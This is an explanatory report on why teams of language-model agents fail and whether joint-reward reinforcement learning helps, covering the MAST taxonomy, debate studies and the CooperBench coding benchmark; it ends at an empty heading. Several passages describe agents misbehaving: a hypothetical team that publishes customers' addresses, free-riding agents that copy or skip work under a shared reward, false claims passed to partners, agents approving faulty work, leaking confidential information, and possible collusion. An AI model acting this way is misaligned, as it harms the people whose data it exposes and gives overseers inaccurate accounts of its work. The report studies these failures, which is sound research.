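# Coordination and safety failures in teams of language-model agents, and reinforcement learning as a remedy

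## How agent teams work and what a shared reward changes

An agent is a language model that works towards a goal in steps. It reads its instructions, takes an action such as running a program or sending a message, reads the result and decides what to do next. The model only produces text, and separate software turns that text into actions, as *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) explains. An agent team, called a multi-agent system in the research literature, is a group of agents whose outputs combine into one result.

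Agent teams often do worse than a single agent given the same work, and agents that are each safe alone can do harm together. One proposed remedy is reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number (the reward), and training makes the behaviour that earned high scores more likely. Developers usually reward a model for its own answer, but to train a team they can reward every agent for what the team achieves.

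Suppose a shop asks a team of agents to add a button to its website that downloads past orders as a spreadsheet. A planner breaks the request into steps, a coder writes the code, and a tester runs it and reports what fails. Planner, coder and tester are the agents' roles. A planner that also assigns the work and combines the results is called an orchestrator. The agents may run on different models, or on one model with a separate set of instructions for each agent. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, defines such a system as one with at least two participants whose outputs can affect one another, regardless of how many models it uses.

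The usual training of these models does not depend on whether the button works. *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers pretrain most language models independently and do not optimise them for coordination. The coder's model may have been rewarded many thousands of times for correct code, but never for code that a tester could check against a planner's notes.

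*Single-Agent Scaling Fails Multi-Agent Intelligence* (Hu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which tested 41 open models from the Qwen and Llama families, gives little reason to expect teamwork to improve automatically with general ability. Between the first and third generations of Qwen, the accuracy of models with about 8 billion parameters rose from 0.23 to 0.64 on ordinary mathematics, coding and science questions, but only from 0.44 to 0.55 on questions about other people's beliefs and emotions. On questions drawn from coordination games, the accuracy of models of this size in both families stayed roughly flat, between 0.2 and 0.35, up to Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. These are question-and-answer tests of models from 2023 to 2025, so they measure knowledge about coordination more than coordination itself.

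Most builders of agent teams have relied on instructions instead. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) notes that well-known systems such as MetaGPT and ChatDev, which divide software work among agents in different roles, follow a handwritten protocol, and that their agents do not learn. Less is public about commercial products. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey with a cut-off in May 2026, found the clearest public example of trained coordination in Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot. OpenAI and Anthropic describe parallel agents in Codex and Claude Code without disclosing whether they train the agents to coordinate.

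### Local and joint rewards

In a simple example, two agents each write half of a data file. Agent A is more likely to use format X, and agent B is more likely to use format Y. A local reward is a score based only on an agent's own output. Here, each agent gets 1.0 for its usual format and 0.8 for the other. A joint reward is a single score for the team's result, given to every agent. The file is readable only if both halves use the same format, so the joint reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise.

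| A writes | B writes | A's local reward | B's local reward | Joint reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Y | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| X | X | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Y | Y | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Y | X | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

With local rewards, A's best choice is X and B's is Y, whatever the other agent does. Both agents then earn full marks, but the file is useless. Adding the two local rewards does not help, because the mismatched pair totals 2.0 and either matching pair only 1.8. A developer could add a bonus for matching formats, but would then have to foresee every other way two outputs can clash. Liu and colleagues make a similar case against individual rewards, arguing that they need careful design for each role and can give agents conflicting incentives.

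With the joint reward a mismatch earns nothing, so training pushes the agents towards a match. It does not matter to the reward which match. Let p be the probability that A writes X and q the probability that B writes X. The expected joint reward is then

J = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q),

and its rate of change with p is 2q − 1. Training therefore moves A towards X if B writes X more than half the time, and towards Y if B writes it less. Say that p starts at 0.9 and q at 0.2. The pair matches 26% of the time, and each agent feels a pull towards the other's habit. If both learn at the same rate, the weaker habit gives way and the pair settles on X. B's local score drops from 1.0 to 0.8, and the team's score goes from 0 to 1.

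The gain comes from training on the joint reward, and telling agents that they share one does much less. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) found this with a small two-player game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog. She can turn a light on or leave it off at no penalty, remove a wall for a penalty of 5 so that Bob sees the animal too, or quit for a joint reward of 1. Bob can quit for 0.5 or guess the animal, which earns the pair 10 if he is right and loses them 10 if he is wrong. Two players who have never agreed what the light means should remove the wall and take a certain 5, since guessing from an arbitrary signal averages 0. In one recorded game, Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, used "light on" for the cat, but GPT-5.2, as Bob, took it to mean the dog and called that the natural convention.

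Pairings of different models scored well below 5 on average. More capable models did not reliably do better. Two fairly small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe strategy that several larger ones missed. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, while GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2 had. Prompting can also help. When Hayler and colleagues put the same short statement of coordination principles into every agent's prompt, the agents consistently took the safe 5. Coordination is harder in their game, which pairs strangers, than when one developer controls every agent and can train them together.

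### The Dec-POMDP

Researchers describe such problems with a model called the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Decentralised" means that each agent picks its own actions, and "partially observable" that each sees only part of the situation. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the actions taken in it. Amato defines a Dec-POMDP as the tuple

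⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Oᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩.

Liu and colleagues apply a slightly shorter version to language models, with a prompt as the observation and a complete response as the action. For the spreadsheet button, the parts are these:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the software team |
|---|---|---|
| I | The set of agents | Planner, coder and tester |
| S | The possible states of the whole situation | The code, the test machine and what the shop really wants |
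| Oᵢ | What agent i can observe | Its prompt, including messages and test output |
| Aᵢ | The actions open to agent i | Its full response: a plan, a piece of code or a report |
| T(s, a, s′) | The probability that joint action a turns state s into s′ | How the code and the shop's request change after the responses |
| O(a, s′, o) | The probability of each combination of observations o | How the surrounding software fills the next prompts |
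| R(s, a) | The joint reward | For instance, 1 if the finished button works |
| H | The horizon, or number of steps | The limit on turns |
| γ | A discount on later rewards, between 0 and 1 | 1, if the number of turns is fixed |

The joint action a contains one action from each agent. In a strict Dec-POMDP, every agent acts at every step, but a team whose agents take turns still fits if the waiting agents take the action "do nothing".

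A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. A language agent's policy is determined by its model's weights. Agent i's policy, πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), gives the probability of action aᵢ after the history hᵢ of its own observations and actions. The aim is to find the set of policies with the highest expected discounted sum of joint rewards, E[Σₜ γᵗRₜ].

Finding the exact best set of policies is infeasible in all but tiny cases. With two possible observations, two actions and three steps, an agent can face seven histories, which allows 2⁷ = 128 fixed policies. Two agents then have 16,384 combinations, and with five steps they have about 4.6 × 10¹⁸. Practical methods try policies and improve them, without a guarantee of finding the best combination.

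Much of the difficulty would disappear if the agents could share everything they see without delay or overhead, because, as Amato points out, the team would then face the same problem as a single decision-maker. Language agents can write to each other, and *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) includes message channels in its version of the model. But sharing all information is rarely practical, and a coder that receives only the planner's summary of a request still has a partial view.

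### Training with a joint reward

In centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), training can use every agent's prompts, messages and outputs, and even parts of the state that no agent sees. Once training ends, each agent acts only on what it can see itself. In the software team, for example, a program that evaluates the coder's work during training could also use the tester's prompt and the shop's original request, although the finished coder will see neither. Amato contrasts CTDE with full central control, which needs constant communication and scales badly as agents join, and with fully separate learning, in which each agent treats its changing teammates as part of its environment.

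Many CTDE methods train an extra model, called a critic, to estimate how well the whole team is doing. Liu and colleagues argue that standard critics scale poorly to the enormous range of text a language model can write, so they build on an algorithm that needs no critic.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced that algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), for single models. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question, scores each one, and compares it with the rest of the group. The result of the comparison is the advantage, a measure of how much better an attempt scored than a baseline:

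Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where rᵢ is the reward of answer i, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a model gives four answers to a mathematics question and only one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. GRPO applies an answer's advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in it. The update makes the tokens of the right answer more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. GRPO also limits how far the model can change in one update and how far it can move from a reference version of itself.

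These figures depend on how the standard deviation is calculated, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. Dividing by three instead of four gives a standard deviation of 0.5 and advantages of +1.5 and −0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives rare successes more weight. If two of the four answers had been right, each right answer would have received +1.0 under the divide-by-four convention. A single right answer therefore counts 1.73 times as much as each of two right answers, compared with 1.5 times if GRPO only subtracted the mean. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards questions on which the answers vary little in correctness.

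When every attempt in a group scores the same, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. The two agents with clashing formats match in 26% of attempts at the start, so about 30% of groups of four attempts contain no match (0.74⁴) and give them nothing to learn from. If A always wrote X and B always wrote Y, no group would contain a match, and the agents would learn nothing from the joint reward however long they trained.

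Each attempt by a team is a joint rollout, a complete run of all the agents at a task, recorded for training. The multi-agent version of GRPO gives every agent the same advantage for a rollout. Working out which agent or step earned a shared reward is called credit assignment, a problem that *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a report on older methods, traces to Marvin Minsky in 1961. If the button works because the coder ignored a muddled plan, the planner still receives the full reward. Such errors average out over enough attempts. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, showed that a shared reward pushes each agent in the right direction on average, but that each agent's update is noisy because it also reflects the luck of all the others. A shared reward also allows free-riding, in which an agent contributes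 little but receives the same reward as its teammates. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, counter this by subtracting from the team's reward what the team would have earned without the agent. In their two-agent team, a Thinker proposes reasoning and a Solver writes the answer, and the Thinker gets no credit if the Solver would have succeeded alone.

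Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found free-riding in a pair of agents that shared a reward for the final answer. One agent was supposed to plan and monitor, and the other to carry out the reasoning. After training, the reasoning agent often copied or summarised its partner's text, or left its turn blank. The pair scored 75.0% on a set of 500 mathematics problems before training and 74.4% after it. That drop of three problems is too small to show that training did harm, but training brought no gain. Adding an instruction against trivial replies raised the score to 75.6% but did not restore the reasoning agent's earlier influence. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the behaviour to a term in the training formula that favours conversations with fewer turns, so the shared reward was not the only cause.

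### Coordination failures and safety failures

A coordination failure occurs when a team falls short because its agents' actions do not fit together, even though each agent could do its own part. In the spreadsheet project, the coder might write dates with the day first while the tester checks for dates with the year first. Either format would work if both agents used it, but the mismatch makes the test fail and may lead to a long exchange of repairs to working code.

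A safety failure occurs when a team produces harmful content or takes a harmful or unauthorised action, whether or not the task succeeds. For example, the planner might ask for tests on realistic data. The coder, which has access to the order database, copies 500 real orders into the test folder. The tester finds a fault and attaches the folder to a report on a public website, as it does with all its reports. The coder fixes the fault and the button works, but the customers' addresses are now public. A check of either agent alone could easily have missed the danger, because the tester had no access to the database and the coder published nothing.

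*SoK* separates the two kinds of failure with a similar rule. Yang and colleagues count a loss of accuracy or agreement as a security failure only if it violates a stated protected property or boundary. They also ask whether the harm depends on the interaction, since an agent that would have leaked the addresses by itself tells us little about teams. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) had already warned that the safety of single agents does not assure the safety of a group, partly because agents built on the same model may fail in the same way at the same time, and because agents may collude.

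Fixing the dates would not have protected the customers. A joint reward of 1 for a working button is still 1 when the addresses are public, because the reward has no term for disclosure. Training on this reward could even make disclosure more likely, if real orders reveal faults that invented ones miss and the team learns to use real orders more often. Likewise, barring the coder from the order database would keep the addresses private but would not settle the disagreement over dates. A joint reward can cover both problems only if someone writes both into it, and harm is usually harder to score than a working button. Research on classical teams offers limited help. Amato observes that safe methods in that field mostly enforce constraints someone has already specified, such as keeping robots from colliding, and treats agents that cooperate in ways harmful to others as largely outside the field's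 present scope.

### How language agents differ from classical ones

The Dec-POMDP and CTDE come from multi-agent reinforcement learning, a field that developed through work on games, robots and traffic signals. Its agents usually choose from a short list of actions. Alice, in the game with the light, has four. A language agent can write any text, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible responses of 200 tokens. Researchers can treat each token as an action, which keeps the list of actions manageable but makes every episode very long. They can also treat the whole response as one action, which shortens the episode but makes the list enormous. Liu and colleagues chose whole responses, partly because a reward for a single token is seldom informative, but they call the best choice an open question.

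Classical agents also tend to start from nothing, whereas language agents bring habits from pretraining. These habits can help a great deal. Amato reports an evaluation in which language agents, given the rules and some hand-built support but no training for the task, were competitive with trained agents at Overcooked, a cooking game in which everyone sees the whole kitchen. At Hanabi, a card game with hidden information, they reached only about half the score of the strongest trained methods. Habits can also make agents respond to details that should not matter. When Hayler and colleagues renamed the signals "light on" and "light off" as a red and a blue light, without changing the payoffs, the GPT models removed the wall more often and Qwen3-14B less often. A team's training therefore starts from whatever conventions its models have absorbed, such as A's preference for format X.

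Training a language team also takes a lot of computation. Classical methods often run huge numbers of simulated games that take little computation, but a language team has to generate long texts for every rollout, and GRPO needs many rollouts of each task. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question. For a team of three, 64 attempts would require at least 192 responses, one from each agent per attempt. *FlexMARL* (Jiang, Sang and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from a team of agents that assists merchants at the Chinese retailer JD.com. Most interactions finished quickly, but the longest took nearly 170 seconds, and under the usual scheme the update had to wait for the slowest. A few core agents handled over 76% of the requests while others were idle. With a fixed share of the hardware reserved for each agent, average utilisation during the training phase was 18.8%.

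## What 1,642 recorded runs show about how agent teams fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces from seven open-source frameworks for building agent teams for their paper *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* A trace is the written record of one run, with its messages, actions and tool results. They sorted the problems in these traces into 14 failure modes, which they call the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). They presented the work at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

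They count a run as a failure if the team does not achieve the task's intended goal. By that measure, the teams failed on 41% to 86.7% of tasks. Their chart of failure rates omits OpenManus, one of the seven frameworks.

| Framework | How the team works | Tasks | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG2 | Agents converse in a pattern the developer chooses | Competition mathematics | 41.0% |
| MetaGPT | Software roles pass work down an assembly line | Writing small programs | 60.0% |
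| Magentic-One | An orchestrator directs specialist agents | General assistant questions | 62.0% |
| ChatDev | A simulated software company works in phases | Writing small programs | 66.7% |
| HyperAgent | A planner directs agents that find, edit and run code | Fixing real software bugs | 74.7% |
| AppWorld | A supervisor directs one agent per app | Errands across apps such as Gmail and Spotify | 86.7% |

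The rates in the table come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the frameworks. They also don't show that a single agent would have done better. Cemri and colleagues cite earlier work that found teams often gain little over a single agent, or over sampling several answers and keeping the best. CooperBench, a later benchmark for pairs of coding agents, directly compares pairs with a single agent.

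### How the taxonomy came about

Six experts read about 150 traces from five of the frameworks, averaging more than 15,000 lines per trace. They started without a list of expected failures. Each expert described the problems in a trace, compared them with problems in earlier traces, and continued until they found no new kinds of problems. This took each of them over 20 hours.

Three annotators then tested whether different people would apply the resulting list in the same way. They measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

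κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases on which two annotators agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. On the first five traces kappa was only 0.24. The annotators rewrote, merged and split the definitions, tried again on fresh traces, and eventually reached 0.88. If chance alone would produce agreement half the time, a kappa of 0.88 means that the annotators agreed in 94% of cases. The whole exercise used 15 traces, however, so it says little about the rarest modes.

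Because reading 1,642 traces by hand would have taken far too long, Cemri and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model label them using the taxonomy's definitions. Its labels agreed with the experts' at a kappa of 0.77, and at 0.79 on two frameworks the team had not used to build the taxonomy. In the dataset, 210 traces are marked as human-annotated, and the other 1,432 (87%) have only o1's labels.

### The three categories and their most frequent modes

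In the October 2025 version of the study, system design issues make up 44.2% of failure labels, misalignment between agents 32.3%, and failures of task verification 23.5%. One run can receive several labels. In the April version, based on just over 200 traces, the shares were 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%. In an earlier count from the sample used to build the taxonomy, verification failures made up 31.4%. System design was the largest category each time, but the exact shares depend heavily on which traces are included.

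System design issues start with how the developer set up the team, although many only become visible during a run. They include the most frequent failure mode of all, step repetition (15.7%). In the team that builds the spreadsheet button, the coder might rewrite a function that already passed its test. If the planner is unaware of termination conditions (12.4%), it might keep requesting improvements after the button works. In the third large mode, disobeying the task specification (11.8%), the team produces something other than what the user asked for. For instance, ChatDev was asked to write a chess game that accepted moves in standard notation, such as "Qd4", but delivered one in which players typed pairs of board coordinates.

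Misalignment between agents covers failures in their exchanges. The most common failure in this category is a mismatch between reasoning and action (13.2%), as when a tester writes that the dates are in the wrong format and then approves the code. The next two are task derailment (7.4%), in which the work drifts from its goal, and failing to ask for clarification (6.8%), as when a coder guesses which orders count as "past" instead of asking the planner. An agent working alone can also act against its own reasoning, so a label in this category does not prove that teamwork caused the problem.

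Task verification failures involve the final check. Sometimes the check is wrong (9.1%), sometimes it is missing or incomplete (8.2%), and sometimes the team stops too early (6.2%). ChatDev's reviewers often checked little more than whether the code would compile, so a chess program could pass their review and still accept illegal moves.

### The phone agent's missing message

One AppWorld trace shows a failure that either of two agents could have prevented. A supervisor agent needed contact details from a phone app and told a phone agent to log in, giving an email address as the username. The phone agent read in the app's documentation that the username had to be a phone number, but it did not tell the supervisor. It tried the email address, and the login failed. The supervisor did not ask what format the app required, and after several more exchanges it marked the task as failed.

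Cemri and colleagues use the trace to illustrate information withholding. The supervisor, by staying silent, also failed to ask for clarification. This was clearly a coordination failure, because both agents had the abilities they needed. The phone agent had found the rule, and the supervisor only had to supply a different username. Information withholding is rare, accounting for only 0.85% of the labels in the full dataset, about one-eighteenth the share of step repetition.

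### What could repair the failures

Cemri and colleagues tried repairs on ChatDev, whose agents play roles such as chief executive officer (CEO), chief technology officer and programmer. In some runs another agent made decisions that belonged to the CEO. The researchers rewrote the role instructions to give the CEO the final say. With the same underlying model, the number of successful programming tasks rose from eight to eleven out of 32 (25.0% to 34.4%). The new instructions included other changes, so the CEO's authority may not explain the whole gain, and three extra tasks could easily be luck. In the chart of failure rates, unmodified ChatDev has a success rate of 33.3% on tasks of the same type.

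A larger change to the workflow did better. ChatDev normally moves through its phases once, but Cemri and colleagues let it loop back until the agent acting as chief technology officer confirmed that every review comment had been addressed. Success reached 40.6%, which left 19 of the 32 tasks unsolved. They conclude that isolated fixes are often not enough. They compare agent teams to human organisations, where capable people can fail badly under a poor structure, and conjecture that better models alone will not remove the failures.

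The study proposes strategies for each category and mentions reinforcement learning as a direction for research, but it does not match each mode to one type of remedy. The grouping below is an interpretation based on the modes' definitions, and no experiment has tested it.

| Most direct remedy | Failure modes, with share of labels | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A clearer specification | Disobeying the task (11.8%) or the role (1.5%) | 13.3% |
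| A change of workflow | Step repetition (15.7%), unaware of termination conditions (12.4%), no or incomplete verification (8.2%), premature termination (6.2%), loss of conversation history (2.8%), conversation reset (2.2%) | 47.5% |
| A training signal | Reasoning-action mismatch (13.2%), incorrect verification (9.1%), task derailment (7.4%), failing to ask for clarification (6.8%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), information withholding (0.85%) | 39.3% |

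Ordinary software can handle much of the middle group by counting repeated steps, storing the conversation, and keeping a task open until a test has run. The last group depends more on judgement, because there is no simple rule for deciding which of the many facts an agent has just read are the ones its partner needs.

A joint reward might help in the phone agent's case. Suppose the agent mentions the username format in one attempt out of four, and only that attempt succeeds. GRPO would then make that message more likely. A local reward for following the supervisor's instructions could make it less likely, because the phone agent followed them exactly when it tried the email address. But if the agent didn't mention the format in any of the four attempts, it would learn nothing from the joint reward.

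Several of these assignments are debatable. A better test could catch much incorrect verification, which would move another 9.1% to workflow. The chess example falls under specification, but the request for standard notation was already clear, so training agents to follow instructions might help more than a longer prompt. A joint reward for the final result would do little to reduce repeated steps in runs that succeed anyway, unless the developer penalized the team for using time or computation.

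How often a failure occurs is a poor guide to how much damage it does, and Cemri and colleagues separate fatal failure modes from those a run can survive. In December 2025, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) returned to this distinction with IBM Research, applying MAST to agents on ITBench, a benchmark of IT operations such as diagnosing server outages. Runs could survive some messy behaviour, but the fatal modes included agents not knowing when to stop and acting against their own reasoning. Cemri, Pan and colleagues recommended that ordinary code, not the language model, should end a task, and only when there is evidence, such as a cleared alert, that it is done.

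The original traces come mostly from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation, but that analysis also gives some idea of how the findings apply to newer models. Failed runs with Gemini 3 Flash showed 2.6 failure modes on average, compared with 5.3 for the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Gemini, the stronger model, tended to fail at a single point, while small errors by GPT-OSS-120B often led to further ones. Incorrect verification was nearly universal. With better models, agents may therefore fail in simpler ways but still misjudge whether they have succeeded.

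### When agents debate

MAST has only a few failure modes for what happens inside a conversation. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, looked more closely at debates, in which several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. They ran 7,300 debates with open-weight models on subjects including medicine, finance, coding and ethics. Of these, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those lasted more than one round.

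In 94.9% of those 3,211 debates, the agents failed to recover from an error that the discussion gave them a chance to correct. In 83.4%, they had trouble reaching a sound consensus, for example because they agreed too early. The 94.9% figure is less striking than it looks, because a debate that ends wrongly has almost by definition failed to recover. The comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative, and MAST's percentages have no such comparison.

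| Error | Share of successful debates | Share of failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Failed recovery | 37% | 94% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Persistent wrong framing of the question | 8% | 60% |

At least one error appeared in 91.2% of the successful debates. Agents made reasoning mistakes equally often in successful and failed debates, but the two differed in whether the agents corrected those mistakes. When the initial majority was wrong, the group reached the right answer only about a third of the time. Minority agents who began with the right answer changed the group's answer in 5.8% of all debates and failed to do so in 13.5%.

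Going from three to seven agents had no significant effect on the failure rate, because reasoning errors became rarer but the group suppressed correct minorities more often. Giving the agents a search tool cut failures from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require several facts. Some teams that seem to argue badly may therefore mainly lack information, which is a reason for caution about the training group in the table above. Pitre and colleagues studied only debates, not teams that divide work or share files.

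### Agents with different owners

The teams in MAST work for one user, so an agent should nearly always share useful facts with its teammates. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) studies agents, such as a buyer's agent and a seller's agent, that work for different people or organisations and hold private information. It covers more than 2,500 recorded runs across 488 scenarios, using recent models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and identifies 20 failure modes.

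Many agents never contacted the colleague who had what they needed. In one legal task, the lead agent was reviewing a fee letter and reported that an important document, the commitment letter, was not available. A communications analyst listed in its directory had the document, and one message would have been enough to get it. Agents usually asked for a document when the task said which colleague had it, but often did not when they had to work this out from the directory.

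No agent in any run went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. In one test, an agent with web access had to find the winner of the 2026 World Cup. Its built-in browsing tool did not work, so it wrongly told its partner that it had no web access, and the team scored zero. Another agent in the same position made an ordinary command-line request and found the answer. False claims like this spread easily because the partner accepts them and stops looking.

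Private information also changes what counts as a failure. The phone agent should have shared the username format, but a negotiator should withhold its client's highest price. In a dispute over a service outage, two agents agreed on a credit of $24,000 and passed all ten checks of the outcome. But the vendor's agent revealed confidential information about the cause of the outage and scored 4 out of 10 for conduct. A joint reward based on those ten checks would have given both agents full marks. Research on the safety failures of teams has found similar gaps between results and conduct.

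For most of their 20 failure modes, Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest at least one change outside the model, such as a message format that records where a claim came from. They relied largely on automated tagging and make claims about which failures occur, not how often. Even so, their results suggest that newer models still have the verification problems in MAST.

### Failures that MAST cannot express

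MAST describes what agents do, so it barely covers runs that fail for other reasons. For example, an email service might change its interface, causing a request to fail even though every agent did its part. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) presents a broader taxonomy, built from 397 failures in the research literature and 1,196 in public reports on GitHub. It has 65 types of failure and also covers agents that work alone.

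When they matched these types to MAST's 14 modes, 63% of the GitHub failures had no counterpart. They also inspected 50 cases individually and judged that MAST could not describe 39. The two methods disagreed on 14 of the 50, so the exact share is uncertain, but it was well above half by both. Every MAST mode matched at least one of the 65 types, though MAST makes finer distinctions about how agents coordinate.

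Failures of external tools and interfaces made up 26.3% of the GitHub cases and 2.8% of those in the literature. Neither figure measures how common such failures are in working systems. Developers readily report a broken connection, but may not notice or post about one agent ignoring another.

Reinforcement learning cannot teach agents to restore a failed outside service, but it might teach them to notice the failure and try another route. Among 50 failures during tool use and other actions, Li, Bahsoon and Chen found 17 with a visible fix. Ten of these had an external cause, and developers fixed all ten outside the agent. The agent caused the other seven, and developers fixed four of those by changing the agent.

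## Two coding agents working on one codebase

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave the same programming work to one agent and to a pair, providing the single-agent comparison that the MAST traces lack.

Their benchmark has 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries in Python, TypeScript, Go and Rust. Each task asks for two new features in the same version of a library. The features are small, changing an average of 52 lines, and usually touch the same code. Eight of the researchers, all with a background in software engineering, wrote the features, the tests and a reference solution for each feature. They also wrote joint solutions to prove that the features can coexist. In 77.3% of the tasks, the two separate reference solutions conflict when combined.

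In the main test, each agent reads only its own feature's description and works on its own copy of the library. Neither agent can see the other's code. They can send each other messages at any time, and a message appears in the recipient's next prompt. When both have finished, a program merges their two sets of changes, called patches, and runs hidden tests for both features on the result. The pair succeeds only if all the tests pass.

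The first attempt to merge the two agents' patches often fails because Git, the standard tool for combining versions of code, reports a conflict when both patches change the same place. The merging program then tries keeping both agents' lines. If that fails, it calls a small language model that Khatua and colleagues trained to resolve trivial conflicts.

In the control, one agent has to implement both features, but it knows both descriptions and sees all the code. The comparison therefore measures how much performance drops when agents split related work and can't see each other's half.

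### How much the pairs lost

Every model solved fewer tasks as a pair than alone. The table shows the number solved out of 652 and the drop, expressed both ways.

| Model | One agent | Two agents | Drop in percentage points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48.3%) | 183 (28.1%) | 20.2 | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47.1%) | 168 (25.8%) | 21.3 | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36.2%) | 91 (14.0%) | 22.2 | 61% |
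| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (21.6%) | 87 (13.3%) | 8.3 | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 (6.3%) | 30 (4.6%) | 1.7 | 27% |

Khatua and colleagues summarise the GPT-5 and Claude results as 25% success for pairs, around 50% lower than for one agent. This is a relative drop, and it slightly overstates the measured drops of 42% and 45%. Their abstract gives an average drop of 30%, which cannot mean percentage points either, since no model lost more than about 22 points. Across all five models, success fell from 32% to 17%, a relative drop of 46%. The paper also gives a relative drop of 41%, which weights each difficulty level equally.

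The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. Khatua and colleagues suggest that easy tasks leave agents with effort to spare for coordination. On the hardest tasks, a single agent rarely succeeds, so a pair can't do much worse.

Larger groups did worse still. On a subset of 46 tasks, success was 68.6% with two agents, 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent also brought an extra feature, some of this decline would come from the additional work. Assuming features pass independently and at equal rates, a 68.6% chance that two both pass means a 56.8% chance for three and 47.1% for four. The observed rates are lower than these.

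In the version of the study that Khatua and colleagues presented at the Conference on Language Modeling in October 2026, pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks, and agents solved three out of ten under the same constraints. The human result suggests that dividing work does not always hurt performance. The difficulty of the features does not fully explain the agents' failures either, because the best models failed as a pair about half the time even when each agent could build its own feature alone.

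### Agreeing where to work and agreeing what to build

The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, which reduced merge conflicts for most models. With an ordinary Git merge, GPT-5 pairs solved 20.4% of tasks with messages and 13.9% without. But after the merging program had tried its other two methods, the rate was 27.9% in both cases, because the messages had mostly prevented conflicts that the program could resolve anyway. Across the five models, final success averaged 17.1% with messages and 17.6% without.

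Early planning was the factor most strongly associated with fewer conflicts. When the first message contained a plan, 29.4% of runs had a conflict, compared with 51.5% of other runs. Runs without conflicts also averaged 32.6 references to specific line numbers, compared with 22.5 in runs with conflicts. These are correlations, because the researchers did not control which agents planned early, but the association between early plans and fewer conflicts held in seven of eight difficulty bands.

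Plans and line numbers help agents agree on where each will work, which Khatua and colleagues call spatial coordination. Agents also have to agree on what the code should do, which the researchers call semantic coordination and argue was usually missing.

The main example comes from Jinja, a library for filling in templates. Jinja has a function that sorts items into groups, such as customers by city. The first agent had to add an option called `case_sensitive`, off by default so that "CA" and "ca" land in the same group. The second had to add `reverse`, which lists the groups in descending order. Both options belong in the same function definition, so both agents had to edit it.

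The two agents exchanged ten messages, totaling more than 3,000 words. They agreed that the first agent would edit lines 1161 to 1230, and they agreed on where the second agent's option would go. To avoid a conflict, the second agent put both options in its own patch. It then sent a status message giving the default as `case_sensitive=True`, which would put "CA" and "ca" in different groups. The first agent had mentioned that the default should be false. Neither agent could look at the other's code or noticed the contradiction, and the task failed. One message stating the exact default and asking the second agent to copy it would probably have prevented the failure.

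The instructions may have contributed to this pattern. The prompt required agents to prevent merge conflicts and instructed them to divide files by line ranges and share their approach, but it did not include instructions to confirm default values or other details of behaviour. Khatua and colleagues had revised the prompt several times in response to failures and report that better wording brought only marginal gains.

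Conflicts over where to work are also common in real projects. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) replayed merges of 747 pairs of code changes that agents had proposed at the same time. Git reported a conflict in 19.8% of pairs from the same kind of agent and 41.7% of pairs from different kinds. This count can miss failures like the one in Jinja, because Git compares text and does not check what the code does. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) focuses on such failures, using hidden tests to find behaviour that breaks after a clean merge.

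### What went wrong in 50 failed runs

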